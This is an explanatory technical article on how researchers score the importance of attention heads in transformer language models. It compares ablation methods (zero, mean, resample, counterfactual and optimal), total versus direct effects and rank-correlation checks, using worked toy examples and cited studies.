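# Scoring the importance of individual attention heads

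## Attention heads, gates and what an importance score measures

An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A model can have more than a thousand heads, and it depends on some more than others. A head importance score measures how much the model depends on one head.

Engineers who prune a model, deleting parts of it to save memory or time, use importance scores to decide which heads to remove. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, use the scores to choose which heads to study. Scores can also guide the design of new models. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, kept standard attention for the top-ranked heads, and gave the others a substitute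 that requires less computation.

There is no standard method for scoring the importance of an attention head. Some researchers delete the head and see how the model's behavior changes, some estimate that effect from gradients, and some only look at how the head distributes its attention. All these scores are called "importance", but they can rank the same heads differently. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the scores measure different things.

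### What a head computes

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The attention heads in a layer move information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately.

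At each position i, a head reads a vector x_i and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then takes the dot product of q_i with each key k_j and divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The softmax function exponentiates these scaled dot products and divides each result by their total. This gives the attention weights A_ij, which measure how much position i attends to position j. They are positive and sum to 1 for each i. If the scaled dot products for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In a model that writes text from left to right, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

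The remaining steps, in the notation of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j  and  h_i = W_O r_i.

The head takes the weighted average of the value vectors, and its output matrix W_O converts that average into a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. This vector, h_i, is the head's output at position i.

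In most descriptions of transformers, the last step instead joins the averages r from all the heads of a layer end to end and multiplies the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two versions are equivalent, because the large matrix can be split into one block per head, which makes the product a sum of separate head outputs. Each head therefore adds its own term to the residual stream, and a researcher can delete one term without changing the others in the same layer. Even if a researcher removes every head in a layer, the residual stream still carries the earlier results forward.

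The same sum is a reason to be cautious about scoring heads one at a time. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several hidden factors evolve independently. The heads need not each handle separate factors, because the task constrains only their total contribution. A single head may therefore contribute to several computations without performing any of them alone.

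Most current language models use grouped-query attention, a variant in which each group of query heads shares a single set of keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed it in *GQA* (2023) because a model generating text has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, which is slow. Llama 3.1 8B, the example in *QK-Wanda* (2026), has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set.

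"Head" normally means a query head. Each query head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention weights and output, and a researcher can remove that output alone. Tan and colleagues score query heads, and so does *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which covers 1,152 of them in one model. Pruning can call for a different unit, because deleting one query head leaves the shared keys and values in memory. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) therefore selects a key-value head and removes it together with all its query heads.

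### Gates

Since a layer's heads contribute a sum, it is easy to put a number in front of each term:

attention output = g_1 h_1 + g_2 h_2 + … + g_n h_n.

The number g is a gate that keeps the head when set to 1 and removes it when set to 0. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) used gates that take only these two values and called them mask variables. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained the gates and let them take values in between. Each head has one gate, whose value is the same for every sentence, whereas the gates inside many neural networks change with the input.

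For a fixed model and test set, performance is a function of the gate settings alone. The BERT language model that Michel and colleagues studied has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has 144 gates. If each gate is either open or closed, there are 2^144 possible settings, about 2 × 10^43, far too many to try. Scores based on performance summarize this function as one number per head, and the methods differ in which settings they use.

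A closed gate puts zeros where the head's output was, but zeros are only one possible replacement. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, use a more general form, in which a weight α between 0 and 1 blends two versions of the output:

α × (the head's own output) + (1 − α) × (a replacement).

With zeros as the replacement, this is the ordinary gate again.

### Four choices behind every score

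Suppose a paper reports that some head has an importance of 0.25. The number means little until the reader knows four things.

The metric is the quantity whose change the researcher measures. It may be the loss (the error that training minimises), the accuracy on a test, or a logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For example, the sentence "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" should continue with "Anna", so the logit difference is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". It changes with every small shift between the two names, whereas accuracy changes only when the model's answer switches between right and wrong.

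The input data matter as much. A head that helps the model pick the right name may do nothing for arithmetic. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patching experiment supports no claims about the model's behaviour outside the prompts used.

An importance score also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the head's output. The replacement can be zeros, an average output, or the same head's output on some other text. Guo, Du and Chen (2026) argue in *Beyond Importance* that these interventions detect different roles. A component may matter because it carries content specific to the input, so that wrong content misleads the model, or because later computation breaks down without it. In a test of factual recall in the small language model GPT-2, zeroing ranked the first feed-forward block ninth among 24 components. Their own method,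 which also swaps in outputs from similar prompts, ranked it first.

The last factor is the state of the other heads. They may all be present, or some may be missing too. Heads in later layers may recompute their outputs in response to the removal, or the researcher may hold those outputs at their original values.

Tan and colleagues state all four choices explicitly. Their metric, m, is the logit difference between a correct and a false answer. Their data are pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer, for example with one multi-digit number exchanged for another. They replace a head's output with its output on the altered prompt, and they freeze the downstream attention outputs because later heads could otherwise compensate and hide the effect. The score is the drop in m after the replacement, divided by the drop from altering the whole prompt. If m is 5 on the original prompt, −3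 on the altered one, and 3 after replacing one head's output, that head's score is (5 − 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.25.

An ablation replaces a component's output with something meant to carry no relevant information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six settings for an ablation, including the token positions where it happens, and treat the metric as a further choice. They compared seven published studies of circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, and found that no two used the same settings. They conclude that the resulting numbers reflect the researchers' methods as well as the model. One response is to derive the settings from a stated aim. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the best performance that a model could have reached on a task without the component. From this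 they argue that the rest of the model must stay fixed, that the replacement must carry no information about the input, and that the least damaging such replacement is the right one.

### Four meanings of "important"

Even with those choices settled, researchers can want to know different things about a head.

The single-head ablation effect measures whether the model needs a head, given everything else in the model. It is the model's performance with all gates open minus its performance with only that head's gate closed. Michel and colleagues found most heads dispensable by this test, and they describe a head whose removal changes little as redundant "given the rest of the model". Such a head may still do useful work that another head also does.

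An importance score can measure a head's average contribution across subsets of the other heads. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) treats heads as players in a cooperative game and scores each by the average gain from opening its gate, taken over many settings of the other gates. A head that is dispensable in the full model because another head does the same job can still score well, since many of the subsets leave that other head out.

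One way to judge a head is by whether a small model that performs well would keep it. Voita and colleagues add a penalty for every open gate and learn which gates to close during training. This method evaluates heads as a group, so the penalty favors keeping only one of two interchangeable heads. In their experiments, training could also change the weights of the encoder, the part of a translation model that processes the source sentence, while gates closed. The remaining heads are therefore the ones useful to the adapted model, which may differ from the ones the original model relied on.

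A researcher can assess whether a head is active by observation alone, for instance by measuring how long its output vectors are or how sharply its attention concentrates on a few tokens. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve such measures and found that they single out different heads. Activity is also imperfect evidence of influence. Tan and colleagues note that a head can attend strongly to the right token and still have no influence because later components override it, while another with diffuse attention may carry the decisive signal.

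### The four-head example

A toy model small enough to work through by hand makes these differences visible. It has four heads, A, B, C and D, with gates a, b, c and d, and its performance is

f = 4[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] + 3c − d.

Higher values of f are better. With every gate at 1 the model scores 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, and with every gate at 0 it scores 0.

Heads A and B duplicate each other. The square bracket equals 1 if at least one of their gates is open and 0 otherwise, so the pair is worth 4 points and either head alone is enough to get all 4. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR circuit and give redundant backup heads as an example from real transformers. Head C works alone because its term contains no other gate. Head D does harm, and several studies have found real heads that consistently lower performance on the task under study.

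The formula also works for gates between 0 and 1, which some methods require. For example, when a = b = 0.5, the first term is 4(1 − 0.25) = 3.

The example deliberately uses a fixed metric (f), has no input data that could vary, and treats setting a gate to 0 as the only form of removal. If two performance-based methods disagree about these four heads, the disagreement must therefore come from how they change the gates and what values the other gates have at the time. The formula also contains no attention weights or output vectors, so it cannot show whether a head is active.

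### Comparing two rankings

Scores from different methods come in different units, so researchers usually compare the order in which they place the heads. The common tool is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Rank the n heads by each score, take the difference d between the two ranks of every head, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the exact reverse, and values near 0 little relation. Take four imaginary heads, P to S:

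| Head | First score | Rank | Second score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 0.50 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0.40 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| S | 0.10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the second score had swapped P and S instead of P and Q, the sum would be 18 and ρ would be −0.8. Tied heads each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

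Because ρ ignores the size of the scores, it treats a small gap between two heads the same as a large one. It also gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. In a model with 144 heads, two methods could rank the ten most important heads in opposite order, agree on the other 134, and still reach a ρ of 0.999.

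## Removing one head and measuring the change

The most direct way to score a head is to remove it and see how much worse the model gets. Written as a formula, the single-head ablation effect of head h is

E_h = f(all gates open) − f(only gate h closed).

A positive effect means the model did worse without the head. If the metric is a loss, where lower is better, the two terms swap places.

Scoring a model with n heads takes n + 1 runs over the test set, one with each head removed and one with the model intact. This is quick for a small model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small without a GPU, and the whole set of experiments took a little over three minutes. The compute needed grows faster than the model, because a larger model has more heads and each run also takes longer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in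 *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, estimate that it rises as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much compute. They used 10,000 examples per ablation and did not run the procedure on their full-scale models.

In the four-head example, f is 6 with every gate open. Closing one gate at a time gives:

| Head removed | f without it | Effect |
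|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 + 3 − 0 = 7 | −1 |

Head C comes first and D last. A and B tie at zero, although together they supply 4 points.

### Most heads have little effect alone

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2019, Michel and colleagues took an English-to-French translation model whose encoder has 6 layers of 16 heads and replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. They measured the effect with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Removing a head changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and for four of those the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24. Even if no head mattered, about one of the 96 tests would pass that threshold by chance.

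Michel and colleagues repeated the removals on a second test set from a different domain, and did the same with a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In both models, the effects on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5. They took this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important, but two test sets per model are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

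Newer studies also find that the effect is concentrated in a few heads. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched heads one at a time, swapping in activations from another run. Most heads had little or no effect on the model's answer, but a handful in the middle layers had a large one. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B and found little change on most of eight benchmarks. Removing the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the model's score on it by about 40 points.

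A negative effect, like that of head D, means only that the metric improved, and the model itself may have become worse. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, so a model scores well if it predicts much better with more context. Removing a head usually raised this score unless it was an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. They think the removals damaged ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for the context to help with.

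### Why a near-zero effect does not mean that a head does nothing

A score of 0 means only that the model performs equally well without the head when all the other heads are present. Head A scores 0 because its duplicate, head B, is present. If B's gate were already closed, closing A's would lower performance by 4 points, so deleting both heads on the basis of their individual scores would be a mistake.

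*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports on a model that answered 84.3% of a test task correctly. Removing each of four selected first-layer heads on its own lowered accuracy to 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% and 59.6%. These drops add up to 36.6 points, but removing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 69.2 points, to 15.1%. Removing four other heads from the same layer together made no difference. Judged alone, the head whose removal lowered accuracy by 1.2 points looks almost useless. It may well matter more once the others are gone, but no run removed only the other three, so its share of the combined drop is unknown.

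A head can also score near zero because the test data never requires it, or because the test set is too small to detect its effect. In the translation model, removing any one of the 88 heads without a significant effect changed BLEU by too little to distinguish from noise, but most of these removals probably still changed some of the model's output.

### Total and direct effects

Removing a head changes the residual stream that every later layer receives, which may change those layers' outputs. If the later layers recompute their outputs from the changed stream, the resulting change in the model's output is the head's total effect. The direct effect includes only what the head adds to the output, with the outputs of later components held fixed.

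McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both in the language of causal inference. Let Y be the output, such as the logit of one token. With the signs arranged to match E_h, the definitions are:

total effect = Y(intact) − Y(head replaced, later components free to change)

direct effect = Y(intact) − Y(head replaced, later components fixed at their intact values)

They also define an indirect effect, measured by keeping the head's output unchanged and setting the later components to the values they would have had after the ablation.

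Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head adds an extra 1.5 when the first is removed. The first head's direct effect is 2, and its total effect is 0.5. Another head might add nothing directly to that logit but supply information that a later head needs in order to add 3. Its direct effect is 0, and its total effect is 3.

The direct effect is much cheaper to compute. A model gets its logits by rescaling the final residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix W_U, the unembedding. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, provided that one holds the rescaling factor σ at its original value. A head's contribution is then

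(h / σ) G W_U,

where h is the head's output at the position of the prediction and G is a learned scaling of each dimension. This equals the direct effect of replacing the head with zeros. One ordinary forward pass gives it for every head at once, and researchers call the method direct logit attribution. For other replacements, *Successor Heads* (2023) subtracts the head's output at the end of the model and adds the replacement there.

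McGrath and colleagues compared the total and direct effects of ablating whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a component also deprives later ones of its output. The main reasons were self-repair, in which later layers make up for the loss, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading token's logit but lower it less when an attention layer stops raising it. Early layers, however, had large total effects and almost no direct effect. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect.

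Direct attribution and ablation can also disagree about single heads. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases where a language model writes a wrong plus or minus sign mid-calculation. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the wrong sign led by 5.19 logits on average. The head that direct attribution ranked highest added 0.36 logits to the wrong sign, but ablating it reduced the lead by only 0.17 and corrected none of 147 errors. Two heads in Gemma-3-27B made no direct contribution, yet on integration problems removing one lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45 and removing the other raised it by 0.51. Agarwal and colleagues think that later feed-forward layers pass on what these heads write.

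Whether to use the total or the direct effect depends on the purpose. An engineer who prunes a head needs the total effect, because removing the head also changes what later layers compute. The direct effect is more useful for finding which heads contribute directly to the answer in the intact model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of intervention, rescaling direct contributions to the logits in one experiment and closing gates in another.

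The total effect also depends on the token positions at which the head is removed. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) removes a head at every position, which also blocks its influence through earlier positions that later layers read. Agarwal and colleagues intervene only at the position where the model writes the sign, which leaves any influence through earlier positions intact.

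### Keeping the attention patterns fixed

A compromise between these two measures lets later components react in some ways but not in others. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, call it pattern-preserving ablation and describe it as two runs on the same input. The first run leaves the model intact and records every head's attention weights. In the second, the researcher removes the chosen head and makes all the others use the recorded weights. Later heads still receive changed values, but changes in their queries and keys no longer affect how they distribute their attention. Tan and colleagues restrict the reaction further in *HydraHead* by freezing the outputs of later attention layers.

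Olsson and colleagues argue that fixed patterns are a principled choice for models with only attention layers. The logits of such a model are a sum of terms from the heads, apart from a rescaling, and with fixed patterns the relationship is almost linear. This no longer holds in models with feed-forward layers, where removing a head can shift a feed-forward layer's input enough to break some of its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. A feed-forward mechanism may also draw on two heads and still work reasonably well with one.

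The choice of method may not always matter in practice. Aoyama and Wilcox got similar results with both methods when they removed heads from GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters and tested how well the models' predictions matched human reading times. But this is one application in fairly small models, and in the larger models above, later components can change a score considerably.

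### Removing the wrong thing by mistake

All of this assumes that the code really removes a head. Huang audited an existing ablation program and found that it did not.

Programs normally place the heads' weighted averages end to end and multiply the resulting vector by one large matrix, the output projection. Each head has its own slice of the vector before the multiplication, but afterwards every number can contain contributions from all the heads. The faulty program set a head-sized slice to zero after the multiplication.

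For example, suppose a layer has two heads whose averages are 2 and 3, and a projection that outputs their sum and difference, (5, −1). Removing the first head means setting the 2 to zero before the projection, which gives (3, −3). Zeroing the first number of the output instead gives (0, −1), which removes part of each head's contribution and keeps the rest.

The correct method also works for single query heads under grouped-query attention if the slice has the right width. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* takes the head width from the model's specification, because it does not always equal the residual stream width divided by the number of heads.

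Huang compared the faulty and correct methods on a copying task. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and GPT-2 small had to predict the fourth. A head's score was the drop in the log-probability of the right word. Across the 144 heads, the two methods' scores correlated at 0.057 (0.110 by rank), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty method changes the model's output, so it produces a plausible-looking ranking, and the error is not apparent from the results. Huang's code therefore tests that the intervention zeroes the requested slice before the projection and leaves the other slices unchanged.

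### Accuracy at its floor and ceiling

Huang used log-probability because accuracy was too coarse. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but the mean log-probability of the right word was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. Removing a head can cut that probability by a third without changing accuracy, as long as the right word is still ranked first. On a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, the model got every sum wrong, so accuracy could not fall, but the mean log-probability of −7.44 still could.

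### Checking that the top heads stand out

With 144 heads, some will look important by luck. Huang therefore chose the top five on 100 copying examples and measured their effects on another 100. The heads ranked almost identically in the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. This shows that sampling noise was small, but both halves came from the same template and word list, so the ranking may not hold for other kinds of text.

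The five heads had a mean effect of 0.412 on the new examples. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random groups of five heads, and another 1,000 groups that had the same number of heads in each layer as the top five but excluded those five. No group in either set reached 0.412. The second set controlled for layer because four of the top five heads were in the first two layers, where any head might have a larger effect than elsewhere.

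Huang tested whether these heads matter for copying in particular. The test subtracted their mean effect on arithmetic from their mean effect on copying and compared the difference with that of random groups of heads. Huang also repeated the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2 with 72 heads.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of faulty and correct scores | 0.057 | 0.001 |
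| Heads shared by the two top fives | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Rank correlation between the two halves | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Mean effect of the top five on new examples | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Mean effect of random groups | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Mean effect of layer-matched groups | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying effect minus arithmetic effect, top five | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| The same difference for random groups | 0.011 | 0.023 |
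| p-value for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, the difference between the tasks was not significant. It shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in the one larger run, with 500 examples per task, that Huang had committed to in advance. The figures in the table imply that removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the arithmetic answers by about 0.27 on average, roughly two thirds of the effect on copying. The model may need these heads for almost any text. DistilGPT2 passed the test, so the failure is not general. Arithmetic is also a weak control, because neither model could do it even before any heads were removed.

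The location of the five heads is another reason for caution. The copying task is a minimal test of induction. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reported candidate induction heads in GPT-2 mostly from the middle layers onward, whereas Huang's five are in the first two layers and the last. Huang claims only that removing them has a repeatable effect, and a larger effect than removing comparable heads, not that they perform induction.

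The study covers two small models from one family, one data split and one control task. The error in the code would arise in any model with an output projection, but the effect sizes and the failure to show task specificity may not generalize. Huang also replaced head outputs only with zeros. Setting a head's output to exactly zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, so part of each measured effect may come from that state rather than from the loss of what the head computes.

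## What to put in place of a removed head

Researchers can replace a head's output with zeros, an average, its output on another text, or a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. A head's score can depend heavily on the replacement, although *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), an overview of the field, presents zero and mean ablation as variants of the same procedure. When Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, replacing the typical component's output with zeros did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant.

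### Five replacements

Let A(x) be a head's output on the input x. A(x) and its replacement each have a value at every token position. The replacement goes in before the output projection, because Huang found that zeroing a slice after the projection does not isolate the head.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing | The whole output, including any part that is the same for every input |
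| Mean | The average of A over a reference set of inputs | The part that all reference inputs share | The variation between inputs |
| Resample | A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | The shared part and the normal range of values | The link to x, with information about x′ in its place |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π turns x into a matched input without the task-relevant information | Everything that x and its match have in common | The task-relevant information |
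| Optimal | a*, the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss | Whatever constant suits the later layers best | The variation between inputs |

Li and Janson call a method a total ablation if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the matched input depends on the original one. Adding random noise to the head's output is also partial, because the result still contains the original output.

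### A head with a constant offset

The four-head example cannot show how these methods differ. Suppose instead that a head writes a single number, 10 + s, where s is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half. Later layers pass it on unchanged, and the damage is the average squared change in this number.

- Zero ablation turns 11 or 9 into 0, so the damage is (121 + 81)/2 = 101.
- Mean ablation inserts 10, which is always off by 1, so the damage is 1.
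- Resample ablation inserts the right number half of the time and is off by 2 the other half, so the damage is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.
- For optimal ablation, a constant a does damage (a − 10)² + 1. This is lowest at a = 10, where the damage is 1.

The counterfactual ablation score here depends on which matched inputs the researcher chooses. If each match has the opposite s, the damage is 4. If each match is a neutral input on which the head writes 10, the damage is 1.

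The choice can also reverse a ranking. Take a second head that writes +3 or −3 with equal probability and has no offset:

| Head | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 10 + 1 or 10 − 1 | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Writes +3 or −3 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

The first head scores eleven times as high as the second under zero ablation, but only a ninth as high under the other three methods. In general, if a head's output has mean μ and variance σ², the four scores are μ² + σ², σ², 2σ² and σ². *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) splits a head's output in the same way, into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

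The average part of a head's output contains no information about the input, but later layers were trained with it present. Suppose a neuron in the next feed-forward block outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 8, or 0 if its input is lower. With the first head intact, the neuron receives 9 or 11, plus a number between −1 and 1 from the other heads. This total is always at least 8, so the neuron passes on what the other heads contribute. With the first head set to zero, the total never reaches 8, and the neuron outputs 0 for every input. The first head's score then includes the loss of the other heads' contributions.

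Whether the offset should count depends on the purpose. If an engineer deletes a head and puts nothing in its place, the model loses the offset, so the zero-ablation score is the relevant one. But pruning can also preserve the offset. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) delete a head and add its average output to the residual stream as a fixed vector. In GPT-2 small, this replaces about 197,000 weights with 768 numbers. Mean ablation exactly predicts the damage to a model pruned this way.

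### When the average is a poor substitute

In the example above, the mean is the best possible constant. Li and Janson point out that this holds whenever the later computation is linear in the head's output and the loss is the squared change. In a real model, most of the computation after a head is far from linear, and the mean can then be arbitrarily bad.

The average of a head's outputs may be a value that the head never produces, and later layers may respond to it as badly as they do to zeros. For example, suppose a head writes +1 or −1 equally often, and later layers use only the square of that number. The square is always 1, so the model does not use the sign. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the square becomes 0 and the damage is 1. Inserting a constant 1 or resampling the head's output does no damage.

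### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It can delete information about the input that later layers need, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. In their view, an importance score should measure only the harm from deletion, because the false information comes from the researcher's replacement and not from the loss of the head.

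They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the component's output from the other input, as resample ablation would half of the time, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

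The false information can also conflict with other components' outputs. If one head's output comes from a sentence about Rome and all the others come from a sentence about Paris, later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training, and they may respond incoherently.

Many researchers describe this problem as taking the model "out of distribution", and prefer replacements that keep its internal values realistic. Li and Janson think this is the wrong standard. A neuron's value is usually almost predictable from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention creates a combination that the model has never seen. An unfamiliar combination may also be harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to the original. But a perfectly realistic replacement can still give the model false information, as in the two-label example.

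Another solution would be to train the model with dropout, which sets random components to zero at each step so that later layers learn to work without them. Zero ablation would then be a good measure of the effect of deletion. Li and Janson object that this changes the model the researcher wanted to understand. Dropout also encourages the model to spread each job over many components, which makes each one's contribution harder to identify.

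### Why the optimal constant gives the lowest loss

No total ablation can have a lower average loss than optimal ablation, and Li and Janson prove this in a few lines. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the head's output is always a. A total ablation draws its replacement A from some distribution that does not depend on the input. The inputs that happen to receive a particular value a are therefore a fair sample of all inputs, and their average loss is g(a). The method's overall loss is the average of g over the values it draws, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

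loss = E[g(A)] ≥ min g(a) = g(a*).

For the head with the offset, g(a) = (a − 10)² + 1. Zero ablation always substitutes 0, which gives g(0) = 101. Resample ablation substitutes 9 or 11, and g is 2 for both. No mixture of replacement values can bring the average of g below 1, because g has its minimum of 1 at a = 10.

All total ablations delete everything the head conveys about the input, so Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond the optimal ablation score comes entirely from spoofing. But optimal ablation does not always remove spoofing completely. If a head always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no neutral value to replace its output with, and even the best constant will cause some spoofing.

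The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the input. It also does not show that the lowest loss is the right measure of importance. That follows only if one accepts the paper's starting question of how well the model could have performed without the component. The paper acknowledges that it has no fully precise definition of importance and that there may be no way to prove one measure correct.

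### The test on indirect object identification

Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, in which the model has to supply the right name in prompts like the earlier sentence where Tom hands the bill to Anna. They scored 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks) by ablating each one alone. For counterfactual ablation, the matched prompt had the same wording but other names, chosen at random.

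The loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the ablated and the intact model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss is never negative. Even a head that makes the model's answers worse gets a positive score, because removing it changes the predictions.

Even mean ablation required several decisions. One study averaged each component's output over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position. Because the prompts differ in length, the average at the last position of the longest prompt would have been the component's own output on that prompt, so the study pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. In zero ablation, it did not zero the padding token at the start of every prompt, because heads often attend to that token when no other token gives a strong signal, and its value carries no information about the input.

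For optimal ablation, the constants started as these averages and were adjusted by gradient descent. Each head's constants were trained in the space before the output projection, where vectors have a twelfth as many dimensions as in the residual stream. This saves memory and prevents the constants from writing in directions that the head could never reach.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
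|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |
| Optimal score as a share of this score (median) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Average score | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |

Counterfactual mean ablation, in the fourth column, inserts the average output over the matched prompts.

If excess damage is spoofing, then false information accounts for almost nine tenths of the typical component's zero-ablation score and two thirds of its mean-ablation score. The mean and optimal scores were equal in the linear example, so the gap between them here is a sign of how nonlinear the later computation is. The rankings differ less than the sizes of the scores. Mean and resample ablation order the components almost equally well by the counterfactual standard, and zero ablation is clearly the outlier.

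The correlations do not measure accuracy, because nobody knows the true importance of these components. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard because they consider it probably the best of the earlier methods. A matched prompt shares most of its tokens with the original, so the outputs taken from it rarely conflict with those of the other components. Li and Janson also argue that optimal ablation may be better, and a correlation between the two methods cannot show whether it is.

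For the median component, the optimal score is 88.9% of the counterfactual score, yet the average counterfactual score is more than eight times the average optimal score. A few components must therefore have counterfactual scores far above their optimal ones. These may be the components that carry the names, since the matched prompt makes them supply names that are not in the sentence. A researcher studying the task would most want to score those components correctly, so the high overall correlation is only limited reassurance. The test also covers only one task and one small model.

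### The costs of counterfactual and optimal ablation

Researchers have to design the matched inputs for each task, and many tasks may have no good design. In the greater-than task, a model completes sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. Changing 89 to 01 removes the relevant constraint and leaves every other token in place. But if "Paris is a city in the country of" is paired with "Paris is not a city in the country of", the extra word moves every later token one place along, so most positions would receive an output that belongs to a neighboring word. Li and Janson note that tokens also fail to line up when directions list their steps in a different order, or when a word is misspelled and the model splits it into more tokens.

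Resample ablation has the same weakness. The greater-than prompts all follow one template, and resampling does relatively little damage there. The IOI prompts follow several templates, so a randomly drawn prompt may differ from the original at almost every position, and resampling does much more damage.

Counterfactual ablation also leaves some of a head's information in place, because the matched prompt has the same sentence structure as the original. A head that only conveys this structure would score close to zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. The score is therefore useful for isolating how the model handles the names, but misleading as a measure of how much the model depends on the head.

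Optimal ablation works on any task, but it requires a separate training run for each head, while zero and mean ablation require none. Gradient descent may also stop before it reaches the true minimum. The score is then too high, but still lower than the mean-ablation score if training starts from the mean and makes progress.

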